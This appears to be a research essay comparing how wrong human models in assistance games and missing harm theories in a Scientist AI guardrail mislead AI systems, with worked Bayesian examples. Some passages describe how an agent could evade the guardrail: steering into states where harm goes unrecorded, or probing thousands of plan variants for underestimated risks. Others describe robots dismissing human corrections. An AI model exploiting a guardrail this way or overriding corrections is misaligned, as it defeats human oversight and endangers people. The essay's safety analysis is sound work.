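| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, and a very low β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, avoiding the laptop, with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

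The method failed in the third case because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, which gave the robot an explanation that fit them well but was wrong. Other people took paths that passed near the laptop, and the robot became less confident when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. In the fourth case, the robot's list was right, but people didn't behave as its model predicted. The best path by the robot's measure brought the cup down to the table immediately, while most people lowered it gradually.

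Bobu and colleagues then adapted the method to corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is how much people are assumed to mind effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height. If someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, the sideways force is wasted as far as the robot can tell. The difference in the denominator is then 10 − 9 = 1. If the sideways force is 4, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and the estimate of β is 16 times lower. In that case, the person probably wants something other than a change in height.

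In a study with 12 new participants, the robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it to correct the fault. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than using a fixed β when the robot had no feature for the fault, and the two methods performed about equally well when it had one. Participants also reported significantly less unwanted learning with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

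The robot still has to decide what to do when β is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction is reasonable if the robot would otherwise learn something false about cups, but dangerous if the person was trying to stop the robot. Under the check for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, the robot does the opposite and obeys when the fit is poor.

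### When the wrong goal fits perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a wrong goal combined with a wrong human model can predict behaviour perfectly. Predictive checks on that behaviour cannot detect this combination of errors, however much data there is.

Bobu and colleagues faced a harmless version of this problem. They had to fix the overall size of a goal's weights by assumption, because choices reveal only the product of β and the weights. They also acknowledge two more serious limits. Their method can't distinguish a wrong list of goals from a wrong Boltzmann model. And the more goals a robot considers, the more likely one of them is to fit a few demonstrations by accident, so detecting the error takes more data and more varied data. A longer list of goals is more likely to include the right one, but it also makes it harder to notice when the right one is missing.

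Estimating β can hide an error. Suppose a driver makes 200 trips, and on 50 of them the quick road passes a school. The driver takes the slow road on 45 of those 50 trips and on 15 of the other 150, or 60 trips in total. A robot whose model leaves out schools treats all 60 as mistakes and sets β so that it predicts 60 mistakes in 200 trips. Its prediction therefore matches the total. For the 50 school trips, it predicts 15 slow trips when there were 45, but someone would have to think of checking those trips separately to find the error.

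In *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) found the same effect in physics. They estimated hidden physical quantities from noisy, indirect measurements, using a model that could represent only some of the possible patterns. The model estimated how noisy the measurements were and counted whatever it couldn't represent as noise. As they made the model worse, the share of measurements within its predicted range changed by only two percentage points, but the share of hidden quantities within its credible intervals dropped from 85% to 33%.

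The proposed remedy is to compare the size of the errors in different directions instead of looking at their overall size. Pure noise is equally large in every direction, while a missing pattern usually makes the errors larger in some directions. The test detected the problem every time in a case where coverage had fallen to 55%. It needs repeated measurements of the same kind, can't detect a missing pattern that looks exactly like noise, and sometimes flags harmless errors.

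These were not models of people, but a similar approach could work for an assistant. A driver whose "mistakes" cluster near schools is probably acting on a goal that the robot's model leaves out. The robot can infer a missing goal from the size of β alone only if it already knows how reliable the person normally is.

### Harm that the data don't show

Many of Scientist AI's predictions are easy to score. If it gives 1,000 statements about tomorrow a probability of 10% each, about 100 of them should turn out true. Bengio and colleagues define a statement as observable if someone may record it directly or could deduce it from such records. They note that some observable statements will never be checked, such as those about a moment that nobody recorded.

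A guardrail's estimates of harm are much harder to score. Serious harm is rare, so a dangerous underestimate can look accurate for a long time. Suppose a guardrail estimates the risk of each action at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 actions, there is still a 37% chance that nothing has gone wrong. An auditor would need about 3,000 harmless actions in a row to be 95% confident that the true risk is below 1 in 1,000. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a trained network that could confidently underestimate the peak surge of a Category 5 storm, with no warning unless someone ran diagnostic tests.

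The guardrail also determines which of its estimates anyone can test. If it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. If it allows the action, people may not learn that it underestimated the risk until the harm occurs.

In the cooling example, both theories fit the existing records, so checking those records can't reveal that the additive attacks the seals. The test in which six of 20 systems leaked barely changed the guardrail's estimate, but a predictive check would show that something was wrong, because under the 2% theory six or more leaks would occur in about one such test in 500,000. However, the factory can get that warning only by running the additive.

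In other cases, the data never show whether harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues consider a system in which a language model judges, perhaps unreliably, whether each outcome is harmful. Scoring the guardrail against those judgments would only measure how well it agrees with the language model, so a harm that both overlook would not lower its score.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

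Faulty records can make the wrong theory look better than the right one, which is worse than hiding an error. This can happen with the two theories Bengio and colleagues describe, one about harm that occurs and one about harm that someone records.

If a factory records leaks in an incident log, the two theories make the same predictions as long as the log is accurate. Keeping a more careful log therefore doesn't favor the correct one.

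Suppose the pressure drops in a way that almost always means a leak, but nobody makes an entry. With the figures used earlier, the odds on the correct theory fall by a factor of 99. If the two theories started out equally probable, two missing entries like this leave the correct one with a posterior of about 1 in 9,800. A cautious set with an α of 0.001 would then exclude it. A predictive check would make this worse by flagging the correct theory as a poor fit and passing the wrong one.

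The lower bound on the true theory's posterior doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the theory that generates the data. Here the data are log entries, so that theory describes recorded harm. The guarantee therefore limits the probability that a leak appears in the log, but the factory needs a limit on the probability of an actual leak.

An agent may also cause these failures deliberately. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the record of harm is reliable except in a few hard-to-reach states, an agent can try to reach those states so that harm goes unrecorded. A second record that fails independently, such as a regular inspection of the pipes, could reveal the harm, but someone would have to set it up before the first one failed and make sure that the agent couldn't interfere with it.

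### Detectors for amortized inference

Scientist AI's use of amortized inference complicates the checks further. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* notes that a network trained to output posteriors may have learned the model badly, so a failed predictive check could mean that either the model or the network is wrong. Passing a check is also less reassuring, because a posterior distorted by misspecification can still look legitimate.

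Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, therefore built a detector that examines the data before the network produces a posterior. Their system compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, and learns during training to arrange these summaries so that those of data simulated from the model form a standard bell-shaped cloud. If the model is right, the summaries of real data should land inside the cloud. The detector measures how far they are from the cloud and flags the data if the distance is larger than 95% of those found for simulated data. It doesn't need examples of the true process.

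The errors the detector catches depend on what information the summaries keep. One test involved estimating the two coordinates of a cloud's centre, for which two summary numbers were enough. With two numbers, the detector caught centres that came from an unexpected region but missed errors in the spread of the points and in the noise. With four, it caught all of these errors, but the estimates became less accurate when the model was wrong.

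A second test used a model of how people make quick decisions. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses from wandering attention, or a mixture. Fast guesses did the most damage to the posterior and also produced the largest distance from the cloud, followed by the mixture and then slow responses.

The third test used a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. Schmitt and colleagues generated data from three versions of the model that each lacked one component. With five time series, the detector caught nearly every case. With only one, it caught 99.8% of cases when the missing component was government interventions, 79% when it was the process of reporting infections, and 63% when it was the disease's carrier stage. The detector raised no alarm on the real German data from March and April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues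 concluded that the model was well specified. That conclusion is too strong for a single time series, since the detector missed 37% of the simulated cases in which the carrier stage was missing.

Researchers have since proposed several alternatives:

- *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) combines 300 tests for local distortions with three tests of overall fit, which helps to show where the model goes wrong.
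- *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) treats disagreement among several trained networks as a warning sign. In its main example, a classical test of fit was about as sensitive.
- *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a distance like Schmitt and colleagues' to decide when to correct the inference, but can miss small amounts of contamination.

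*Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference* (Akbari, 2026) compared detectors on simulated observations from two X-ray telescopes. The detectors included a posterior predictive check and a version of Schmitt and colleagues' distance. The score below is the chance that a detector rates a faulty observation as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Error in the model | Best score on a single observation |
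|---|---|
| A missing emission line | 0.97 |
| Gas that covers only part of the source | 0.84 |
| The wrong type of background spectrum | 0.66 |
| An energy scale that is off by 3% | About 0.5 |

The line missing from the model was easy to detect because it added X-rays at one energy, which the model couldn't reproduce. The shifted energy scale changed the whole spectrum smoothly, so changes in the model's other parameters could compensate for it. Comparing how probable each model made the data didn't reveal the shift either.

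This undetectable shift was nearly harmless. It biased the estimated slope of the spectrum by about 0.02, at most about a tenth of the slope's stated uncertainty, while the strongest missing line biased it by about 0.20 in bright sources. But undetectable errors can be large. In Grozavescu and Girolami's experiments, checks on the measurements passed while the estimates that mattered became badly wrong.

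These detectors would be difficult to apply to Scientist AI. They flag data that the model is very unlikely to have produced, but a class that includes programs of any length can produce almost any data. Bobu and colleagues faced the same problem with long lists of goals. A guardrail also has to evaluate an action before there are any results to test. A detector might flag a question about a new additive as unlike anything in the training data, which would be a good reason to be careful, but it couldn't determine whether the additive was dangerous.

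### Who is in a position to notice

An assistant's user can compare what it does with what they want, which gives them information that no check on past behaviour contains. Participants in the Minecraft experiment could see a misplaced block and break it. In Bobu and colleagues' study, people noticed when the robot changed parts of the task that had been right. The robot may still treat the objection as a mistake, but the person who objected knows that something is wrong.

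An auditor of Scientist AI may see only that the estimated chance of a leak is 1.5%. The auditor can't tell from that number that the system has overlooked a chemical reaction. Detecting the error requires another estimate to compare it with, or enough knowledge of chemistry to produce one.

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the system can return the intermediate statements it used to reach an answer, so the auditor could get more than a number. A chemist might read the statements and notice that none mentions the seals. Noticing an omission is harder than spotting a false statement, because everything on the list could be true. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so the list might be incomplete.

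They also suggest testing whether the system gives consistent answers when someone paraphrases a question, translates it or asks about a contradictory claim. These tests would help catch a badly trained network but not a missing theory, since a posterior without the true theory can be perfectly consistent.

If the guardrail blocks harmless actions, users will quickly notice and complain that they can't get their work done. But nobody will complain about a dangerous action it allows until that action causes harm. Designers who rely on complaints would therefore tend to make the guardrail less cautious, whether or not its theories are right.

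For tasks with quick and visible results, a wrong human model is easier to detect than a missing theory of harm. The difference shrinks when results are slow or hard to judge. An assistant that misjudges how much a client cares about the future could manage their pension badly for 30 years, and the client might not find out until they retire. Someone who stays up all night talking to a chatbot may enjoy every conversation and never object.

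## Which error does more damage when inference is approximate

The harm an unnoticed error does depends partly on how inference is computed. Neither design can do exact Bayesian inference on realistic problems, so approximation adds its own errors to any errors in the assumptions.

### What more computation can fix

Let $Q$ be the trained network's answer to a question, $P_n$ the exact posterior's answer and $P^*$ the true probability. Then

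$$|Q-P^*|\;\le\;|Q-P_n|+|P_n-P^*|$$

The first term on the right is approximation error. The second comes from misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Training changes only $Q$, so more computation can shrink the first term but not the second. In the cooling example, more training would move a half-trained network's estimate from 2% towards the posterior's 1.5%, and so slightly away from the true risk of 30%.

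Bengio and colleagues claimed in their 2025 proposal that more computation reliably makes Scientist AI more accurate, whereas more training makes language models more deceptive. They expected accuracy to improve because the network learns from examples that the world model generates, so it never runs out of training data. This is a good reason to expect $Q$ to approach $P_n$, but $Q$ approaches the truth only if $P_n$ is close to it. Bengio and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 paper, where they assume convergence to the posterior instead of proving it and note that accuracy need not improve steadily along the way.

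They also recommend a safety margin that reflects the approximation error. Suppose the guardrail's limit is 5% and the network's estimates may be off by four percentage points. The guardrail then blocks anything with an estimate above 1%, including the additive. If more training brings the estimates within 0.1 percentage points of the posterior, the guardrail blocks only estimates above 4.9% and allows the additive. The wider margin had been protecting the factory from an error it wasn't designed for, and the extra training removed that protection.

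### How training can miss a good theory

One of the methods that Bengio and colleagues propose for training Scientist AI is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object step by step, such as a theory one clause at a time, and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. For a theory $T$, the score $R(T)$ is its prior times its likelihood. If there is only one way to build each theory, a common training loss is

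$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,Q(T)}{R(T)}\right)^2$$

where $Q(T)$ is the probability that the network produces $T$, and $Z$ is its estimate of the total score of all theories. If the loss is zero for every theory, $Q(T)$ is exactly the posterior. But the network is trained only on the theories it actually builds.

Suppose there are two theories. Theory A has a score of 4 and gives an action a 0.001 probability of causing harm. Theory B has a score of 6 and gives it 0.3. Their posteriors are 0.4 and 0.6, so the correct estimate of harm is

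$$0.4\times0.001+0.6\times0.3\approx0.18$$

If training never produces B, the network can give A a probability of 1 and set $Z$ to 4. The loss on A is then zero, but the estimated probability of harm is 0.001, which is 180 times too low. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) warns that the training loss can look as if it has converged while the network is badly wrong about regions it hasn't discovered.

A cautious set wouldn't help, because the guardrail can take the highest estimate only among theories it has found. The estimate can also be too low when the network finds B but gives it too little weight. If B has a weight of 1%, the estimate is only 0.4%, and B needs a weight of about 16% to push the estimate above a 5% threshold.

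Getting B's details slightly wrong would matter much less. If the network found B but calculated that it predicted harm with a probability of 0.2, the overall estimate would be 0.12, and the guardrail would still block the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest handling errors of this kind with confidence intervals that reflect the limits of the computation. An interval based only on theories like A could be narrow and still exclude the correct answer.

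A network can miss a theory that has most of the posterior probability, because whether it finds the theory depends on the steps needed to build it. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a chain of states with high reward at the far end. At each state, the network either stops or continues. If it initially continues half the time, it reaches the end of a 30-step chain about once in a billion attempts. Training on the network's own attempts fails to find the right distribution in a reasonable number of training steps.

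According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), paths that the network rarely samples contribute little to training, so the network concentrates on regions that are easy to reach and samples the others even less. A theory of the seals might need the right compound, temperature and type of rubber, none of which improves the score by itself. Training would do little to steer the network toward that combination until the network had sampled it.

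Better training improves coverage. In a biochemical task in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), a standard method found 140 high-scoring regions and an improved one found 867, though we still don't know how many remain. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) trains a second network to propose cases where the first has a high loss, which improved coverage in every task tested. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains several networks in sequence, pushing each towards regions the earlier ones missed.

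Networks trained independently can all miss B for the same reason. *Mixture of GFlowNets* points out that networks with different starting points can still settle on the same regions. Suppose each of five networks has a 20% chance of missing B. If those chances are independent, all five will miss it only once in 3,125 times, but if the same obstacle stops them all, the chance is still 20% and their agreement is misleading.

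Some measures of accuracy also fail to detect missing theories. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) divides the average score of the network's samples by the correct average and caps the result at 100%. Its proposed method reaches 100% in most cases. But if two theories both have a score of 5, a network that finds only one of them also gets 100%. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* warns that the average can be right even when the probability of every individual object is wrong.

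*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives a somewhat encouraging limit on the error in the final distribution. The limit depends on how far training is from a point where it would stop changing the network, and on what the network cannot represent. An engineer would still have to estimate the distance from that point using samples. If all the samples resemble A, training can seem to have finished even though B is missing.

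The best reason for optimism is that a network can generalise. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives the example of a network that finds high-scoring regions at three corners of a grid and might infer a fourth. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the classic alternative, moves through the possibilities in small steps and can take exponentially long to cross a gap between high-scoring regions. But *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) acknowledges that if these regions follow no pattern, there is no reason to expect a trained network to do better. A network trained on three additives that attack rubber may well predict a fourth, but it is less likely to predict a danger unlike anything in its training.

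### Theories that are too expensive to evaluate

A system that finds the right theory must also be able to work out what the theory predicts. In the 2025 design, the network that answers questions may also have to estimate the likelihood of each theory. A detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and identifying them can take a lot of computation. With too little computation, the network underestimates how well the theory fits the data.

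Suppose the true theory gives each observation a probability of 0.8, and an approximate theory that is easier to compute gives it 0.7. After 100 observations, the evidence should favour the true theory by about 630,000 to 1. But if the network can only evaluate the true theory crudely and estimates that probability as 0.6 instead of 0.8, the evidence seems to favour the approximate theory by about 5 million to 1.

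The class is realizable because it contains the true theory. But the system compares theories using approximate likelihoods, and under these no theory describes the data correctly, so the class is in effect misspecified. More observations increase the odds against the true theory, as in Berk's theorem. The lower bound on the true theory's posterior no longer applies either, because the proof of that bound uses exact likelihoods. Unlike ordinary misspecification, this problem would go away with enough computation.

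Bengio and colleagues see a safety benefit in this bias, because a theory that contained a hidden agenda would need extra computation to work out its long-term plans and so would lose weight. But the bias also reduces the weight of a true theory in which harm follows from a long chain of causes or from a real criminal's complicated plans. A simpler theory might predict ordinary events just as well but leave out the harm.

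### How a wrong model makes the approximation worse

The two terms in the error bound can grow together. In simulation-based inference, researchers train a network on data simulated from a model, then use it to interpret real observations. If the model is wrong, those observations may differ from anything in the network's training data.

Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2022, when Cannon and colleagues published *Investigating the impact of model misspecification in neural simulation-based inference*. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) reports that two leading kinds of neural method perform poorly when the model is wrong. In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023), Huang, Bharti and colleagues call the results of such methods untrustworthy and misleading.

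Schmitt and colleagues compared a network's posteriors with those of an established MCMC method. The two were almost the same when the model was right and differed considerably when it was wrong. The network's results also got worse as the gap between the simulation and reality grew. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that the slower MCMC method eventually settles on the nearest hypothesis, which is wrong but has a clear meaning. A network may not find even that hypothesis.

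For example, suppose a model assumes that two thermometers in a tank differ only by random errors of about a hundredth of a degree. The exact posterior for the temperature centres on the average of the two readings. A network that uses only the first thermometer will be almost exactly right on simulated data, so training will do little to correct it. If a thermometer then fails and the readings are 60 and 80 degrees, the exact posterior centres on 70 and the network's estimate is 60. The model's false assumption has led to a ten-degree approximation error that did not show up in training.

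Sometimes a model can't produce the observed data at any parameter value. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) demonstrates the harm with a simple time-series model in which each value is a new random shock plus $\theta$ times the previous shock. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the series has a variance of $1+\theta^2$, which can't be below 1. A real series with a variance of 0.5 would therefore differ from the simulated series used to train the network, whatever the value of $\theta$.

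Huang and colleagues train the network to avoid summaries of the data that the model can't reproduce. In their experiments, this made inference more robust when the model was wrong and kept it accurate when the model was right. But the method could reduce safety, because in the tank the summary the model can't reproduce is the difference between the readings, which is also the best evidence of the fault.

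These findings apply only partly to Scientist AI. Networks for simulation-based inference interpret new data sets, while Scientist AI's network answers new questions about a fixed data set and can also train on real data. But the world model would generate much of its training data. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that a network's quick answers may be incoherent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. If the world model leaves out a danger, a question about that danger could be one of those situations.

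### The limits of planning in an assistance game

An assistant has to infer what the person wants and decide how to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard this is when the game lasts for many rounds and the person's goal can change between rounds.

The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists its response to each human action. A person who knows the menu can choose the entry that best suits their current goal. Useful entries overlap, so each one tends to add less value as the menu improves, and finding the best combination is difficult. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten responses, there are $10^{20}$ combinations of a human policy and an assistant policy.

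Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm. The limit holds even if a single planner controls both players, so it doesn't come from misunderstandings between them.

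This is a worst-case result, so a typical assistant may lose less than 37% of the possible reward. AssistanceZero planned approximately in an enormous game and still helped real people. The 63% guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm. In every round, the person works out what a central planner would do and plays the human part, while the assistant learns how to respond. The person rarely changes strategy, because the assistant has to adapt after each change. Few people would behave like this, so in practice the guarantee assumes a false model of the human.

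The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of goals is fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to help optimally when goals can depend on earlier rounds. The assumption is therefore a serious restriction for an assistant that might change what its user wants.

Approximate planning can make the effects of a wrong human model less predictable. Suppose an assistant is choosing among three plans.

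| Plan | Value under the assistant's model | Real value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 |
| Y | 70 | 90 |
| Z | 65 | −50 |

An exact planner would choose X, a tolerable mistake. A planner that guarantees at least 63% of the best value could choose any of the three, because the guarantee applies to the values in the middle column. It might do better than the exact planner by luck, or it might choose Z and do serious harm.

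### When a search finds the errors

Better planning has a danger too, because it makes an assistant better at finding options that its model overvalues. Suppose 100 options are all worth zero and the assistant's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 options. The more options the assistant considers, the more it overestimates the one it chooses.

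If the model is correct and the posterior is exact, the chosen option is worth, on average, what the posterior predicts, because the estimates already account for uncertainty. A wrong human model or a poor approximation removes this guarantee. In the example, the person just gains nothing, but if the most overvalued options are harmful, a more powerful search will find harmful ones more often.

Bengio and colleagues call outcomes that are valuable only in the model "false treasures". They attribute the problem to training methods that select a single model and overstate its certainty, and they propose averaging over many theories instead. Averaging helps when the theories differ on whether such an outcome is valuable, but it doesn't remove an error that all of them share.

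Scientist AI's predictor doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't search for ones that look good only because of an error. Its errors do damage only when someone relies on them. Suppose the guardrail badly underestimates the risk of one action in 10,000. A person who proposes an action for unrelated reasons is unlikely to hit on that one. But if an agent tries 30,000 variants of a plan and the errors are scattered at random among them, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one variant whose risk is badly underestimated.

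The guardrail can fail even if the agent isn't trying to deceive it. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible plans, 100 of which are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 95 of those. Five harmful plans and 900 harmless ones remain. An agent choosing among these at random would pick a harmful one about once in 180 times. But if the harmful plans are also the most profitable, an agent that picks the most profitable permitted plan will choose a harmful one every time, even though the guardrail blocked 95% of them.

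The accuracy results in the 2026 paper don't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident mistakes become rare as training continues, but they measure rarity over a fixed distribution of questions. An agent that probes the guardrail can keep moving towards the remaining mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some overconfident answers remain after any finite amount of training, and they leave adversarial questions out of scope.

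Bengio (2025) said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that developers will ultimately need to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail. This is sensible, but it makes the guardrail's safety depend partly on the agent it is meant to control. He also suggested rejecting questions with extremely improbable premises and using extra reasoning to close loopholes as they appear. Those defences could correct many approximation errors, but if no theory in the class includes the danger, extra reasoning will only confirm the low estimate.

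### The case for each ranking

The main reason to think a wrong human model does more damage is that the assistant acts on it directly. The assistant pursues the outcomes it overvalues and may treat the person's objections as mistakes. More computation can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. A predictor's false answer to a scientist may cause nothing worse than a failed experiment, and a company can require a second opinion before anyone acts on the predictor's advice.

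But people would use a Scientist AI guardrail where mistakes could be catastrophic. They might also trust it enough to deploy a powerful agent that they would otherwise keep switched off. A missing theory could then lead to as much harm as that agent is able to cause, while a household assistant's mistakes mostly affect one household.

Shared errors make this worse. If 1,000 companies use different guardrails, each with an independent 0.1% chance of missing a certain danger, one will miss it on average. If they all use the same guardrail, the average is the same, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 will miss it. Copies of the same assistant would also share a model of the human, so the same argument applies against relying too widely on either design.

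A wrong human model in an assistance game does more damage than a missing theory in a Scientist AI if the Scientist AI's predictor only gives advice and people check it. If the predictor is instead a guardrail on a powerful agent, the Scientist AI largely loses this advantage, because the agent does the searching that the predictor doesn't. The missing theory then does more damage if the agent can do more harm than the assistant could.

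Poor planning can make an assistant less effective at pursuing a wrong goal, although it can also lead to a worse choice, as in the plan Z example. A guardrail can approve a dangerous action because of poor inference even when its assumptions are true, as in the example of theories A and B.

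## Repairs that do not assume a true hypothesis

Researchers have proposed several ways to cope with a false model. Most still make assumptions about the world or the person, but these are usually weaker than the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right.

### Learning the human model together with the goal

An assistant could learn how a person chooses instead of assuming a formula. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so the assistant needs extra information. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two ways to supply it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In the first, the assistant learns how people plan by watching them pursue goals it already knows, then uses this to infer goals it doesn't know. In the second, it knows no goals but assumes that people are nearly rational. It starts with a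 model of a perfect planner, then adjusts the model and its guesses about the goals together until they fit the behaviour. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

The simulated people moved around small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, some discounted the future unevenly, and some misjudged how often their moves would succeed. Counting a noisy version of each, there were twelve types. Shah and colleagues modelled their planning with a neural network, then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal.

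| How the assistant modelled people | Reward earned, average of 12 types | Moves predicted correctly, for perfect planners |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learned from known goals | 90% | 62% |
| Learned model and goals together, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
| Learned model and goals together, with no starting point | 3% | 72% |

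Learning the model worked better than either standard assumption. In the last row, where the assistant did not assume near-rationality, it predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. With perfect planners, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the reward and the network about 87%, a loss they judged larger than the benefit of learning biases. But learning looks better in their averages across all twelve types, where the exact algorithm earned only 72% because it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones.

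*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoided the planning step by training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This method came close to the maximum score on the same grid worlds. In a simulated robotics task, it inferred where an object should go from gestures that never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% when trained on the true rewards.

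This method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and people must behave the same way after deployment as in training. In a version of the task with misleading demonstrations, the score fell from 78% to 2% when the data was cut from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each. A simulator can supply the labels, but for real people's own goals, someone has to decide what they wanted, which also requires a human model.

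A less ambitious approach is to learn only how reliability varies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes raters' rationality depend on the context and learns it along with the reward. This could help with the earlier example of someone who chose between A and C at leisure, and between B and C in a hurry. Suppose the assistant also sees them choose between A and C in a hurry, and they pick A 73% of the time, compared with 98% at leisure. The log-odds are 1 in a hurry and 4 at leisure, so the person is four times as reliable at leisure. The assistant can then correctly infer that B is worth twice as much as A, but it needs a comparison that appears in both contexts to do so.

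There are also limits on what an observer can learn from a person who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds that if the observer knows only that the person's average regret fades over time, the observer can generally identify only the preferred action in each state. An assistant with only that information doesn't know what to do when the preferred action is unavailable.

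Scientist AI already learns its model of people as part of its theories, so this repair adds little to it. The repair also can't supply a missing theory of chemistry.

### Choosing under every plausible human model

An assistant that can't tell which human model is right could look for an action that is tolerable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start with the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions compatible with the evidence. If $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward function is $r$, they choose

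$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x)$$

In the earlier example, a person picked A over B 70% of the time, and fetching A subtracted 0.5 from its value. Suppose the assistant thinks β could be 0.5, 1 or 5. Fetching A is then worth 1.19, 0.35 or −0.33. If the assistant fetches A, it loses at most 0.33, and if it doesn't, it could miss out on 1.19, so it fetches A. A stricter rule that allowed only actions better than doing nothing under every model would forbid fetching A.

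The guarantee depends on the true reward function being in the set, and adding models to make this more likely weakens the guarantee. Suppose the assistant also considers a person with a β of 0.5 who tends to pick the worse option. Fetching A could then lose 2.19, so the assistant leaves A where it is, and its largest possible loss rises from 0.33 to 1.19. If the set included every way of turning goals into behaviour, each goal would appear alongside its opposite and the rule could guarantee very little. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the best worst case may be too bad to accept. Their method calculates this worst case, so a designer can see when to collect more evidence before deployment.

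Considering several human models doesn't always make a robot more willing to defer. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good expects 0.8 from acting. If it thinks the person errs between 5% and 20% of the time, waiting is worth between 0.70 and 0.85. A robot that maximises its worst case therefore acts, because the person might err often enough to make waiting worth only 0.70. If the robot also allows that its own confidence could be wrong, and that the action might have only a 50% chance of being good, the worst case is 0 for acting and 0.3 for waiting, so it waits.

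Developers of language models use similar rules in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model learned from people's ratings. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains several reward models from different random seeds and optimises a blend of the main model's score and the lowest score in the set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a rule that subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the reward. Both rules detect errors only where reward models disagree. If all the reward models learned from the same ratings with the same wrong model of the raters, they could all make the same mistake.

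Scientist AI's cautious set applies the same idea to theories of the world, and likewise fails if the true one is missing.

### Tempered updating

Tempered updating gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below one:

$$P_\eta(h\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

At $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta=0$ the learner ignores the data.

In the earlier example, the coin is fair but the learner has only two hypotheses, 30% heads and 80% heads. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, ordinary updating puts the odds on 30% at about 800,000 to 1. A tempered learner that raises the likelihood to the power 0.1 puts them at only 3.9 to 1. It gives the next toss a 40% chance of heads, which is closer to the true 50% than the 30% that ordinary updating gives. But after 1,000 evenly split tosses, its odds also reach 800,000 to 1. Tempering means the learner needs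 ten times as many tosses to become this certain of a false hypothesis, but it doesn't add the true one, 50% heads.

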